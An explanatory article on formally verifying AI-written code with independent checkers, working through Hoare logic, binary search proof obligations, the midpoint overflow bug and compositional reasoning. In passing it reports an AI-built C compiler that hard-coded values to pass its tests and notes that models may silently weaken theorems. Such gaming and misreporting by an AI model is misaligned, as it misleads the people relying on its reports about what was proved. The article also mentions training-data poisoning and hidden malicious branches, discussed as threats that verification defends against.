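# Formal verification of AI-generated code by separate checkers

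## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as its designers require. Someone first writes a specification, which states in formal logic what the program must do or must never do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, in a notation precise enough for a machine to check every step. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, but for decades writing a proof took far more labour than writing the program, and only a tiny fraction of software ever had one. Large language models, the AI systems behind coding assistants, can now write the program and the proof together.

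### Tests and proofs

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes an exercise for language models that shows the limits of such testing. A function `add` receives two binary numbers, each a list of zeros and ones, and must return their sum in the same form. With the lowest bit first, six is [0, 1, 1], three is [1, 1] and nine is [1, 0, 0, 1]. One test runs `add` on six and three and checks that the result is nine. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers alone, and a machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The lists in the exercise have no maximum length, so no finite number of tests can cover every input.

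A proof covers every input by argument. Suppose `add` adds two lists of bits the way people add on paper, starting from the lowest digit and carrying. At each position it reads a bit *a*, a bit *b* and the incoming carry *c*, counting a missing bit in the shorter list as zero. It produces a result bit *s* and an outgoing carry *c′* such that *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′*, which has only eight cases to check. Let *X* and *Y* be the values of the remaining bits in the two lists, and assume that `add` handles those correctly, returning *X* + *Y* + *c′*. The whole result is then *s* + 2(*X* + *Y* + *c′*), which equals (*a* + 2*X*) + (*b* + 2*Y*) + *c*, the sum of the two inputs and the carry. So if `add` is correct for lists of one length, it is correct for lists one bit longer. It is correct for empty lists, where it returns the carry, and therefore for lists of every length.

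A proof guarantees only what the specification states. The specification for `add` sets no limit on running time, and it does not apply if a caller passes in a list containing a 7. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the creator of the programming language and proof assistant Lean, gives a larger example. (A proof assistant is a tool for writing and checking formal proofs.) An AI agent converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed buffer returns the original data. The theorem covers every compression level but only inputs smaller than 1,024³ bytes, a limit that came from the way the AI built its proof. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy a round-trip theorem of this kind.

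*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) provides some evidence of how much sampling misses in practice. It describes the verification of a kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware. Before the main work of verifying the kernel's C code began, internal student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects. The verification exposed another 144. The comparison is imperfect because student use is not systematic testing, but many of the 144 were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and some of the simple ones could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

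### The basic terms

The `add` function is enough to illustrate the vocabulary of the field.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement in formal logic of what a program must do, or must never do | For any two lists of bits, `add` returns a list of bits whose value is the sum of theirs |
| Contract | The precondition a function may assume and the postcondition it must establish | Precondition: both inputs contain only 0 and 1. Postcondition: so does the result, and its value is the sum |
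| Proof obligation | One logical statement that needs a proof for the program to meet its specification | For all bits *a*, *b*, *c*, the computed *s* and *c′* satisfy *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′* |
| Checker | Any program whose verdict counts towards accepting the code | A solver that looks for a counterexample among the eight cases and finds none |
| Soundness | The property that whatever a checker accepts is true, under its stated assumptions | A sound checker never accepts an `add` that drops the last carry |
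| Completeness | The property that a checker accepts everything that is true | A solver that runs out of time on a true obligation lacks it |
| Trusted base | Everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to hold of the running program | For `add`: the specification, the checker, the compiler and the processor |

Soundness and completeness trade off against each other. A checker could be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but the first would be useless and the second would be worse, because it would approve incorrect code. Designers give up completeness, partly because they have to. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. A rejection is therefore less conclusive than an acceptance, since the code may be wrong or the author may just not have found a proof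 the checker can follow.

The trusted base is usually larger than newcomers expect. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved the rest correct.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

A language model that writes code can make mistakes, and somebody may have tampered with the model. De Moura warns that an adversary who poisons a model's training data could plant subtle flaws in every system the model touches. Formal verification addresses both dangers by separating the author from the checker. The untrusted author submits a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker that everybody has to trust accepts or rejects the submission.

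A program that the checker accepts will do what the user wants if two premises hold. The first is that the checker is sound, meaning that any program it accepts meets the specification. The second is that the specification is right, meaning that any program that meets it does what the user wants. Neither premise concerns the program's author, so the conclusion holds whether the author reasoned, guessed, copied or set out to deceive.

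Suppose a malicious author hides a branch in `add` that returns zero whenever the first number is 1,000,003. The program now violates its specification on every such input, so no valid proof exists, and a sound checker will reject any proof the author sends. A test suite would expose the branch only if it included that number. But the specification constrains only the returned value, so in a language whose functions can send data over a network, a branch that leaked the inputs would not violate it.

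*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher on verified compilers, extends the arrangement to compilation. An AI writes the program and proof, a proof assistant checks them, and a compiler that has itself been proved correct turns the source into an executable. The user then has to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

The arrangement is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares the task to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. He puts the size of a proof checker at 300 lines of Python, while de Moura asks for a trusted core of a few thousand lines. Either is short enough for a person to read in full, unlike a language model.

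Because checking a proof takes little effort, an unreliable model can also keep trying. Bursuc and colleagues gave each model a file with gaps where the code and proof belonged, screened the answer for known ways of cheating, ran the verifier and returned any error messages to the model. Each model got five attempts on most tasks. The compiler researcher ran a coding agent in a similar loop, sometimes unattended for many hours. In about four days, this produced a 7,800-line proof that one stage of a compiler is correct. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The agent needed guidance in plain language when it got stuck.

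Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing is one of the best uses of language models, since invented nonsense does no harm if the checker rejects it. He adds that getting an invalid proof past the checker is virtually impossible, but this depends on the particular checker being sound. De Moura goes further and writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", whereas a system can fit itself to any fixed set of tests. He reports that a C compiler written by AI agents hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. But the compiler researcher warns that models may silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, and a sound checker will accept a correct proof of the weaker theorem.

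### Why the work needs several checkers

A solver takes a formula about numbers, arrays and the like and decides automatically whether it holds for all values. Dafny and Verus, two languages for writing verified programs, pass their proof obligations to solvers, so the programmer doesn't have to spell out every step. De Moura objects that a solver's bare pass or fail gives an AI little to learn from, and that proofs which depend on a solver's heuristics often break when the solver changes. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) introduces him as the chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean, so he has a stake in the comparison.

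A proof kernel is the small core of a proof assistant such as Lean. It checks that each step of a finished proof follows from the rules of the logic. It does not search for proofs, so it can stay small enough to audit. De Moura wants several independently written kernels to cross-check one another. He also wants the verification to come from a different vendor than the AI, because he sees a conflict of interest in a company checking its own model's work.

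Neither tool can check whether the specification is the right one, so people test the specification itself, for instance by confirming that it rules out programs they know to be bad. Google DeepMind did this in 2026 when it verified the Signal protocol, the encryption scheme behind Signal and WhatsApp. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and both times their system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Two bugs are a small sample, but the test would have revealed a specification too loose to exclude them.

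Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications in their benchmark that a model had translated from one language to another, and found a handful loose enough to allow trivial solutions. For some tasks, they also ran unit tests on the code after the proof had passed. They hid these tests from the models, which could otherwise have written code to fit them. The seL4 project still maintains functional and performance tests alongside its formal proof, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

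### What proof used to cost, and why AI changes the sum

The seL4 kernel is the usual benchmark for the effort of doing all this by hand. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years and, with its libraries and framework, runs to 200,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of the program. The proof does not cover all of the C code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, counts 7,500 verified lines, which exclude the boot code.

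About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 6 person-years of proof. But the proof also had to be maintained as the code changed. One feature added late changed less than 5% of the code but invalidated so many facts already proved about the rest that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

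Kleppmann argues that at such prices, most developers were right not to prove their code correct, because the expected cost of their bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent, and users bore much of the cost of bugs anyway. He predicts that AI will change this by making proofs cheaper and by producing code faster than people can review it, which increases the need for proofs. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. De Moura is more pessimistic about human review. He writes that programmers already accept AI-written changes without reading them, and that careful review never guaranteed that bugs would be caught. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed private communications, went undetected for two years despite such review.

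In what Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. They contrast it with vibe coding, in which a model works from a description in ordinary language and nobody proves the code correct. In September 2025, the models they tried succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most of those tasks involved writing a single function, and the figures are now out of date.

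By the autumn of 2026 the work had moved to widely used software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem present proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's Signal proof is over three million lines of Lean. Start-ups are also working on verification. Kim (2026) reported in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that &Truth raised the money in October, and Soni reports in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that Harmonic extended its mathematical prover to C programs and chip designs. Metz, in The New York Times, also names Axiom, Logical Intelligence and OpenAI as working in the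 field.

Even when proofs become easier to produce, somebody still has to decide what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that this is already the bottleneck. Anthropic's theorems, for example, concern whether programs running on a modelled computer with inputs under 64 MB exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A library could satisfy all of these theorems and still return the wrong answer.

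## Turning a program and its specification into proof obligations

Solvers and proof kernels check logical formulas, not programs, so a tool called a verification condition generator converts the program and its contract into proof obligations, which are formulas without program statements. If every obligation is true, the program meets its contract. In most verification languages, the generator is part of the trusted base. If it left out an obligation, a wrong program could pass even if the solver made no mistake.

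### Hoare triples

In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the method to papers by Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Tony Hoare (1969). Hoare's central notation, in its modern form, is the triple {*P*} *S* {*Q*}, where *S* is a piece of program, *P* a precondition and *Q* a postcondition. The triple means that if *P* is true before *S* runs, *Q* is true when *S* finishes. For example, {*x* ≤ 9} *x* := *x* + 1 {*x* ≤ 10} holds, where := assigns a new value to a variable.

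This reading, which logicians call partial correctness, does not require *S* to finish. An endless loop is partially correct for every postcondition, so an author who could not meet a specification might submit a program that never returns. Total correctness also requires *S* to finish whenever *P* holds at the start.

### Weakest preconditions

To prove a triple, the generator starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the program, computing the weakest precondition, wp(*S*, *Q*), at each statement. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* defines this as a precondition under which *S* ensures *Q* and which every other such precondition implies. In the example above, the weakest precondition is *x* ≤ 9. The precondition *x* ≤ 3 would also guarantee *x* ≤ 10 afterwards, but it is stronger than necessary.

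For programs without loops, three rules do most of the work. The symbol ⇒ stands for "implies", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not".

| Program *S* | wp(*S*, *Q*) |
|---|---|
| *x* := *e* | *Q* with *e* in place of *x* |
| *S*₁; *S*₂ | wp(*S*₁, wp(*S*₂, *Q*)) |
| if *b* then *S*₁ else *S*₂ | (*b* ⇒ wp(*S*₁, *Q*)) ∧ (¬*b* ⇒ wp(*S*₂, *Q*)) |

The assignment rule works because, after *x* := *e*, the variable *x* has the value that *e* had before, so *Q* is true of *x* afterwards exactly when it was true of *e* beforehand. For example, take the sequence *x* := *x* + 1; *y* := 2*x* with the postcondition *y* ≤ 10. Working backwards, applying the rule to the second assignment gives 2*x* ≤ 10, and applying it to the first then gives 2(*x* + 1) ≤ 10, which simplifies to *x* ≤ 4.

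Statements that can crash get an extra condition. Reading `a[i]` from an array of length *n* requires that 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, and adding two machine integers requires that the sum fit in the available bits.

Verifying the whole function then reduces to proving one formula. *The VC Generators*, part of the manual for the Why3 verification platform, gives its form as *Pre* ⇒ WP(*body*, *Post*) for all arguments. The formula can become large because the rule for conditionals copies the postcondition *Q* into both branches. Twenty conditionals in a row can produce about a million copies of the final postcondition. Why3 has an option that avoids this growth by calculating forwards from the precondition.

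Loops need help from the author, because the generator can't know how many passes a loop will make. The author supplies an invariant *I* and, for total correctness, a measure *V*, which is an integer expression that shrinks with every pass. For the loop "while *b* do *S*", the generator then produces these obligations:

- Entry: *I* is true when execution reaches the loop.
- Preservation: *I* ∧ *b* ⇒ wp(*S*, *I*).
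- Exit: *I* ∧ ¬*b* ⇒ *Q*.
- Termination: *I* ∧ *b* ⇒ *V* ≥ 0, and *I* ∧ *b* ∧ *V* = *v* ⇒ wp(*S*, *V* < *v*).

A blog post on the Dafny website gives the example of a method that computes the integer square root of a natural number *N*, which is the number *r* with *r*² ≤ *N* < (*r* + 1)². The method starts with *r* = 0 and adds 1 to *r* as long as (*r* + 1)² ≤ *N*. Dafny cannot verify it until the author adds the invariant *r*² ≤ *N*, because the failed loop condition alone does not imply *r*² ≤ *N* on exit. On entry the invariant is 0 ≤ *N*, which is true. For preservation, wp(*r* := *r* + 1, *r*² ≤ *N*) is (*r* + 1)² ≤ *N*, which is the loop condition. On exit the invariant gives *r*² ≤ *N* and the failed loop condition gives *N* < (*r* + 1)².

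A 2026 course at the University of Washington teaches how a generator does this mechanically. The generator first cuts each loop at its invariant, replacing the loop with straight-line code that asserts the invariant, gives arbitrary values to the variables the loop changes, and then assumes the invariant. After the cut, the only information available about those variables is what the invariant states. A correct loop will therefore fail to verify if its invariant is too weak, which is one way practical checkers are incomplete.

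### Binary search and its eight obligations

Binary search looks for a value *x* in a sorted array *a* of length *n*. It keeps two bounds, `lo` and `hi`, looks at the element halfway between them and discards the half that cannot contain *x*.

```
lo := 0
hi := n - 1
while lo <= hi:
    mid := (lo + hi) / 2
    if a[mid] < x:       lo := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > x:  hi := mid - 1
    else:                return mid
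return -1
```

The division drops any remainder. In the array [2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13], a search for 11 first checks index 2, finds 5 and sets `lo` to 3. It then checks index 4 and finds 11.

The contract has the following parts:

- Precondition: *a* has length *n* ≥ 0, and *a*[*i*] ≤ *a*[*j*] whenever 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *j* < *n*.
- Postcondition: either the result is an index *r* with 0 ≤ *r* < *n* and *a*[*r*] = *x*, or the result is −1 and no index holds *x*.

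The invariant is that 0 ≤ `lo`, `hi` ≤ *n* − 1, and any index holding *x* lies between `lo` and `hi`. The measure is `hi` − `lo` + 1, the number of elements left to search.

Applying the rules produces eight obligations. All those about the body of the loop may assume the invariant and `lo` ≤ `hi`.

| Obligation | What needs proof | Why it holds | Uses sortedness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant on entry | Any index holding *x* lies between 0 and *n* − 1 | Every index does | No |
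| Midpoint in bounds | 0 ≤ `mid` < *n* | The midpoint lies between `lo` and `hi` | No |
| No overflow | Every intermediate result fits the integer type | Depends on the type (see below) | No |
| Invariant kept if *a*[`mid`] < *x* | Any index holding *x* lies between `mid` + 1 and `hi` | Elements up to `mid` are too small | Yes |
| Invariant kept if *a*[`mid`] > *x* | Any index holding *x* lies between `lo` and `mid` − 1 | Elements from `mid` on are too large | Yes |
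| "Found" is correct | *a*[`mid`] = *x* and `mid` is a valid index | *a*[`mid`] is neither smaller nor larger than *x* | No |
| "Not found" is correct | If `lo` > `hi`, no index holds *x* | Such an index would lie in an empty range | No |
| Measure decreases | `hi` − `lo` + 1 is smaller after each pass that does not return | Each such pass discards at least `mid` | No |

The case *a*[`mid`] < *x* shows how a generator arrives at one of these. It starts from the invariant and goes back over `lo` := `mid` + 1, which puts `mid` + 1 wherever the invariant mentions `lo`. The conditional adds the assumption *a*[`mid`] < *x*. Going back over the assignment to `mid` replaces `mid` with (`lo` + `hi`)/2, which the formula below abbreviates to *m*. The loop leaves the array alone, so the precondition that *a* is sorted is still available. The result is:

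*a* sorted ∧ *I* ∧ `lo` ≤ `hi` ∧ *a*[*m*] < *x* ⇒ 0 ≤ *m* + 1 ∧ `hi` ≤ *n* − 1 ∧ for all *k*, (0 ≤ *k* < *n* ∧ *a*[*k*] = *x* ⇒ *m* + 1 ≤ *k* ≤ `hi`)

The first two conclusions follow from the invariant and the position of the midpoint. For the third, take any *k* with *a*[*k*] = *x*. The invariant implies that *k* is between `lo` and `hi`. If *k* were at most *m*, sortedness would give *a*[*k*] ≤ *a*[*m*] < *x*, which contradicts *a*[*k*] = *x*. So *k* is at least *m* + 1. The proof for *a*[`mid`] > *x* is symmetric.

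Only these two obligations need the array to be sorted. The "not found" result also depends on sortedness, but only through the invariant. The contract for a nearly identical program in Marché and Filliâtre's *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL* likewise assumes a sorted array only for the claim that −1 means *x* is absent. On an unsorted array, the program still stops, stays within bounds and returns only indices that hold *x*, but it can miss a value. In [5, 1, 3], a search for 5 checks 1, then 3, and returns −1.

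Termination also needs its own obligation. Suppose an author writes `lo` := `mid` instead of `lo` := `mid` + 1. The invariant still holds after the assignment, and all the other obligations remain provable. But when `lo` is 3, `hi` is 4 and *a*[3] is too small, `mid` is 3, so `lo` stays at 3 forever. Because the measure does not decrease, the program can be proved partially correct but not totally correct.

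Bertrand Meyer explains in Communications of the ACM that the measure contains + 1 because the difference between the bounds may fall to −1 on the last pass if *x* is absent. Marché and Filliâtre use the difference alone, which also works under the rule above because the measure only has to be non-negative when a pass begins. Meyer adds that the base-2 logarithm of the measure also decreases, which limits the number of passes to about 30 for a billion elements.

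### The midpoint that overflows

A signed 32-bit integer can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the overflow obligation for the midpoint is that the invariant and `lo` ≤ `hi` imply `lo` + `hi` ≤ 2,147,483,647. This implication fails when `lo` = 1,500,000,000 and `hi` = 2,000,000,000, because their sum is 3,500,000,000. On a machine where results wrap around, the stored value is 3,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648. The program then tries to read the array at a negative index.

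A counterexample to an obligation does not always expose a real bug, because the obligation covers every state the invariant allows, including states that no run reaches. Here the bug is real. In an array of 2,000,000,001 elements, a search for a value in the upper half sets `lo` to 1,000,000,001 after one pass. The next sum is 3,000,000,001, which is too large.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes how this error survived in a program that had been proved correct. Jon Bentley tested his binary search and published a proof of it in *Programming Pearls* (1986). Bloch's own version in the standard Java library contained the same mistake for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. It takes an array of roughly a billion elements to trigger the error, and Bloch writes that such arrays were inconceivable in the 1980s. In Java the program throws an exception when it uses the negative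 index, whereas in C the results are unpredictable.

The usual fix is to compute the midpoint as `lo` + (`hi` − `lo`)/2. Both bounds are non-negative inside the loop, so `hi` − `lo` cannot overflow, and adding half of it to `lo` gives at most `hi`. For the two values above, this gives 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000 = 1,750,000,000. In exact arithmetic the new formula equals the old one, so the proofs of the other obligations still hold.

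Hackage's *Documentation SBV Examples BitPrecise BrokenSearch* checks this repair with a solver. For 32-bit integers with 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high`, the solver found no overflow and proved that the result equals that of 64-bit arithmetic. Such checks are worthwhile even for one-line repairs. Bloch's original suggestion for C still added two signed numbers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if the sum overflows. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

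Over unbounded integers, no sum is too large, so the original program has no overflow obligation, and the other seven obligations hold for (`lo` + `hi`)/2. Bentley's reasoning was sound for the mathematical integers he had in mind but, as Meyer notes in Communications of the ACM, it fails for computer integers.

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) already gave basic axioms that fit both infinite and finite arithmetic, with a supplementary axiom to select one. For finite arithmetic, a further axiom specifies whether adding one to the largest integer has no result, stays at the maximum or wraps around. The original midpoint fails the overflow obligation if the language treats overflow as an error. If addition wraps around instead, the sum is legal, but the program fails the obligation that the midpoint lies within bounds.

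Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, lets the user choose whether to check for integer overflow. According to Gobra's *Overflow Checking*, these checks are off by default. With them on, Gobra rejects a binary search over very large arrays that uses the original midpoint calculation, and accepts the program once the calculation is repaired. The result also depends on integer size, because Go implementations can use either 32 or 64 bits for ordinary integers. For an array of 2³¹ elements, Gobra reports an error with 32 bits and none with 64. Two checkers can thus give different results for the same source code without either being faulty. A proof that assumes unbounded integers also gives no assurance about a program that runs with 32-bit integers, so anyone who receives a proof from somebody else has to know which arithmetic it assumes.

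### How verification languages present obligations

Dafny, Verus, Why3 and SPARK (a subset of the programming language Ada) rely on solvers, whereas proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq give the author full control over the proof. Tan (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that automation makes proofs quicker to write but restricts what they can express.

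| Language | Where the contract goes | What the user sees | Integers in programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Clauses in the method header | An error at a line of source code if an obligation fails | Unbounded by default |
| Verus | Clauses added to Rust functions | An error at a line of source code if an obligation fails | Rust's machine integers, with overflow checks |
| Why3 | Clauses in its own language, WhyML | One goal per function, or a list of named goals | Unbounded by default, machine integers from a library |
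| SPARK | `Pre` and `Post` in the Ada source | Checks tied to a line and column | Ada's bounded types, with range checks |
| Lean | A theorem about the function, or experimental clauses | Named goals with their assumptions | Unbounded by default; fixed-width types wrap around |

Dafny hides the proof obligations as long as its solver, Z3, can prove them, which often takes little help. The Dafny post reports that only 83 of 326 existing programs failed to verify after all their hints, such as invariants and assertions, were removed. When a program fails to verify, the specification or the code may be wrong, or the solver may need another hint, as it did for the square root.

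Verus verifies programs in Rust, a language common in systems software. Its executable integers have a fixed size, so by default Verus requires a proof that the original midpoint calculation does not overflow. Dafny accepts the calculation unless the author chooses a bounded integer type.

Why3 lets the user see each obligation separately. The proof record *why3session.xml* in Debian's Why3 package covers several versions of binary search. The version over unbounded integers has a single goal, which the solver Alt-Ergo proved in 0.05 seconds. For the 32-bit version, the user split the formula into 20 goals: six overflow checks, two checks that the invariant holds on entry, four that the loop preserves it, two array bounds checks, two checks that the measure decreases, a division by zero check, an assertion and two postconditions. Some kinds of check appear more than once because Why3 counts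 each arithmetic operation, each part of the invariant and each branch separately. The solver CVC5 proved 19 of the goals and Alt-Ergo proved the last, each in at most 0.04 seconds.

SPARK uses Why3 internally, but the programmer works in ordinary Ada syntax. Marché's *Binary Search, SPARK/Ada version* lists 24 obligations for the search function, which a solver proved in 0.77 seconds in total. The program uses the repaired midpoint and a somewhat stronger invariant, that everything to the left of the bounds is smaller than the target and everything to the right is larger. It declares no measure, and none of the listed obligations concerns one. The proof therefore establishes only partial correctness, and it would not catch a missing + 1 that made the program loop forever.

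Each SPARK obligation can be traced to a place in the source. SMT-LIB (2020), a public collection of problems for solvers, includes one from another binary search in SPARK. The problem's name gives the source file, line (27), column (22) and kind of check (overflow). The problem contains 49 assertions for one arithmetic operation, most likely because the solver also needs the surrounding definitions and assumptions. Its recorded status is "unsat", which here means that no values violate the check.

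Lean presents obligations as goals that the author can prove by any means Lean offers. Its tutorial verifies a function that sums an array of numbers. The author states the theorem that the function returns the sum. A tool called mvcgen then requires an invariant, and the author supplies one: the running total equals the sum of the elements so far. Three named goals remain: the sum of an empty list is 0, adding the next element preserves the invariant, and after the last element the total is the sum of the whole array. An automatic tactic, a small program that searches for proofs, proves all three. If it failed, the author could prove the goal by hand.

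Users of Dafny or Why3 have to trust the generator to produce obligations that imply the contract. In Lean, the generator mvcgen has to construct a proof of that implication, which the kernel checks along with the rest of the proof. If mvcgen is faulty, the kernel should therefore reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem.

Lean has recently come to look more like the other languages. The notes for version 4.34.0 describe experimental clauses for writing preconditions, postconditions and invariants inside the program (Lean, 2026). A new generator proves the goals it can and leaves the rest to the programmer. In one example, a function doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, and its contract requires the total to be 2*k* for some number *k*. The invariant is that the running total leaves no remainder when divided by 2. The generator doesn't find *k*, so the programmer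 supplies half the total as its value, along with a short proof.

How a tool reports failures also matters when a language model writes the code. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to translate ten Python functions into WhyML with contracts. After each failure, the model received Why3's error log and tried again, up to ten times. Binary search took eight tries, with reported errors caused by unfamiliar syntax, missing library functions and confused types. The model first carried over Python's floating-point division, then tried real numbers, and finally succeeded with integers. Danial and Khan conclude that Why3's logs give a model too little context to correct itself, but the evidence is weak because they tested only ten functions and one older model.

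Splitting a program into obligations helps an author find the one that fails, but proving each one separately may not be enough to verify the complete file. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used newer Claude models to verify 37 algorithms, most of them far more complex than binary search. They report that a Dafny file can fail even when all its obligations verify in isolation, because small changes in how a proof groups its assertions affect the solver's performance. Their workflow therefore proves the obligations one by one, then reorganises the proof until the complete file verifies within fixed time and memory limits.

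## When proofs of the parts prove the whole

Once a generator has split a program into obligations, different checkers can prove different ones, on different machines and at different times. Five premises must hold for their separate verdicts to show that the program meets its specification. Most of the examples in this table use binary search.

| Premise | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
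| The generator is sound: if every obligation is true, the program meets its specification | The generator omits the check that the invariant survives when *a*[`mid`] < *x*. An author can then write `lo` := `mid` + 2, and a search for 7 in [2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13] returns −1 |
| Every obligation has a proof | Seven of the eight obligations have proofs, but the overflow obligation has none, and the program reads the array at a negative index |
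| Something establishes every assumption that a proof makes | The proof assumes a sorted array, a caller passes an unsorted one, and the search misses a value that is there |
| No proof depends on itself | Two functions do nothing but call each other. The proof of each assumes that the other returns the right answer, and neither ever returns |
| All checkers use the same semantics, meaning the same account of what each statement does | One checker uses unbounded integers and proves that the midpoint is within bounds. Another uses wraparound arithmetic and confirms that no addition is an error. The 32-bit program still reads a negative index |

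A short induction shows that the premises are enough. No proof depends on itself, so the proofs can be ordered so that each uses only the conclusions of earlier ones. The first proof uses none, so its conclusion is true. Each later proof starts from true conclusions, under a single account of what the program's statements mean, so its conclusion is also true. All the obligations are therefore true, and because the generator is sound, the program meets its specification.

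Semantics can differ even within one language. Verus uses one family of types for specifications and Rust's own types for executable code. Bursuc and colleagues report that models translating tasks into Verus often failed to map one onto the other consistently, and they suspect this is one reason the models succeeded less often in Verus than in Dafny. In that setting, the mismatch only made an attempt fail. If separate tools had each checked some of the obligations, each might have accepted its part despite the mismatch.

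### Splitting by function

With contracts, a tool can verify one function without examining the code of the others. A caller has to prove the precondition and may then use the postcondition. For a call *r* := *f*(*e*) that changes nothing except *r*, the weakest precondition is:

wp(*r* := *f*(*e*), *Q*) = *Pre*(*e*) ∧ for all *r*, (*Post*(*e*, *r*) ⇒ *Q*)

The formula does not include the code of *f*. Likewise, the proof of a program that relies on the zlib theorem has to show that the program's buffers are below the theorem's size limit.

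Suppose a function `contains` sorts a list and then calls binary search to check whether *x* is in it. The contract for sorting should require that the result is in order and has the same elements as the original. If the contract omits the second requirement, a sorting function that fills the list with zeros meets it, and the binary search that follows still meets its own contract. But the checker can no longer prove that `contains` gives the right answer for the original list, so verification fails. A contract between two parts of a program can be too weak for the proof to succeed, but it can't let a wrong program through, so only the outermost contract has to match what the user wants.

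A recursive function calls itself, so the proof that it meets its contract assumes that its inner calls meet the same contract. This is sound for partial correctness because, in any run that finishes, the innermost call makes no further calls and so does not rely on the assumption. The calls around it can then be justified one at a time, working outwards. Total correctness also requires a measure that shrinks with each call. Without one, a function that only calls itself with the same input could be proved to satisfy any contract.

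Inner contracts have been hard for models to write. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models each tried to produce verified versions of 303 C functions from three kinds of input. VeriFast, a verifier for C, accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. The rate was near 12% for functions with loops and for concurrent functions. More complete specifications in the input raised the success rate. The best model, Gemini 2.5, dates from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

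### Splitting by component

Components that run side by side, such as a client and a server, don't have a caller and a callee, but each still relies on how the other behaves. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles this by stating what a component guarantees in any environment that meets certain assumptions. In the simplest case only one component makes an assumption:

- *M*₂ guarantees *A*, whatever its environment does.
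- *M*₁ guarantees *P* in every environment that satisfies *A*.
- Therefore *M*₁ and *M*₂ together guarantee *P*.

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) shows that this rule is complete as well as sound, because *M*₂ can always serve as its own description *A*. But using *M*₂ itself saves no work. The rule helps only if *A* is much simpler than *M*₂ and still strong enough to prove *P*, and such an *A* is hard to find by hand.

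Often both components are guaranteed to behave correctly only if their surroundings do, and each one's surroundings include the other. Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications*, call the resulting proof rule subtle for this reason. *A Logical View of Composition* points out that a tempting version of the rule is circular and in general unsound. That version concludes that *G*₁ and *G*₂ both hold if the first component guarantees *G*₁ whenever *G*₂ holds and the second guarantees *G*₂ whenever *G*₁ holds.

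Two components that each store one bit can show the problem. Both bits start at 0, and at every step each component copies the other's previous value. Suppose each component's guarantee is that its bit is 1 at some point. If the second bit is ever 1, the first is 1 a step later, and vice versa. Each guarantee therefore follows from the other, but both bits stay at 0 forever, so neither guarantee holds.

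Now let the guarantees be that each bit is always 0. These are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite step. Write *G*₁(*t*) for "the first bit has been 0 up to step *t*", and *G*₂(*t*) likewise for the second. Three facts are easy to prove:

- *G*₁(0) and *G*₂(0) are true.
- *G*₂(*t*) ⇒ *G*₁(*t* + 1).
- *G*₁(*t*) ⇒ *G*₂(*t* + 1).

Both guarantees hold at every step, by induction on *t*. Each component relies only on the other's behavior at earlier steps, so the proof is not circular.

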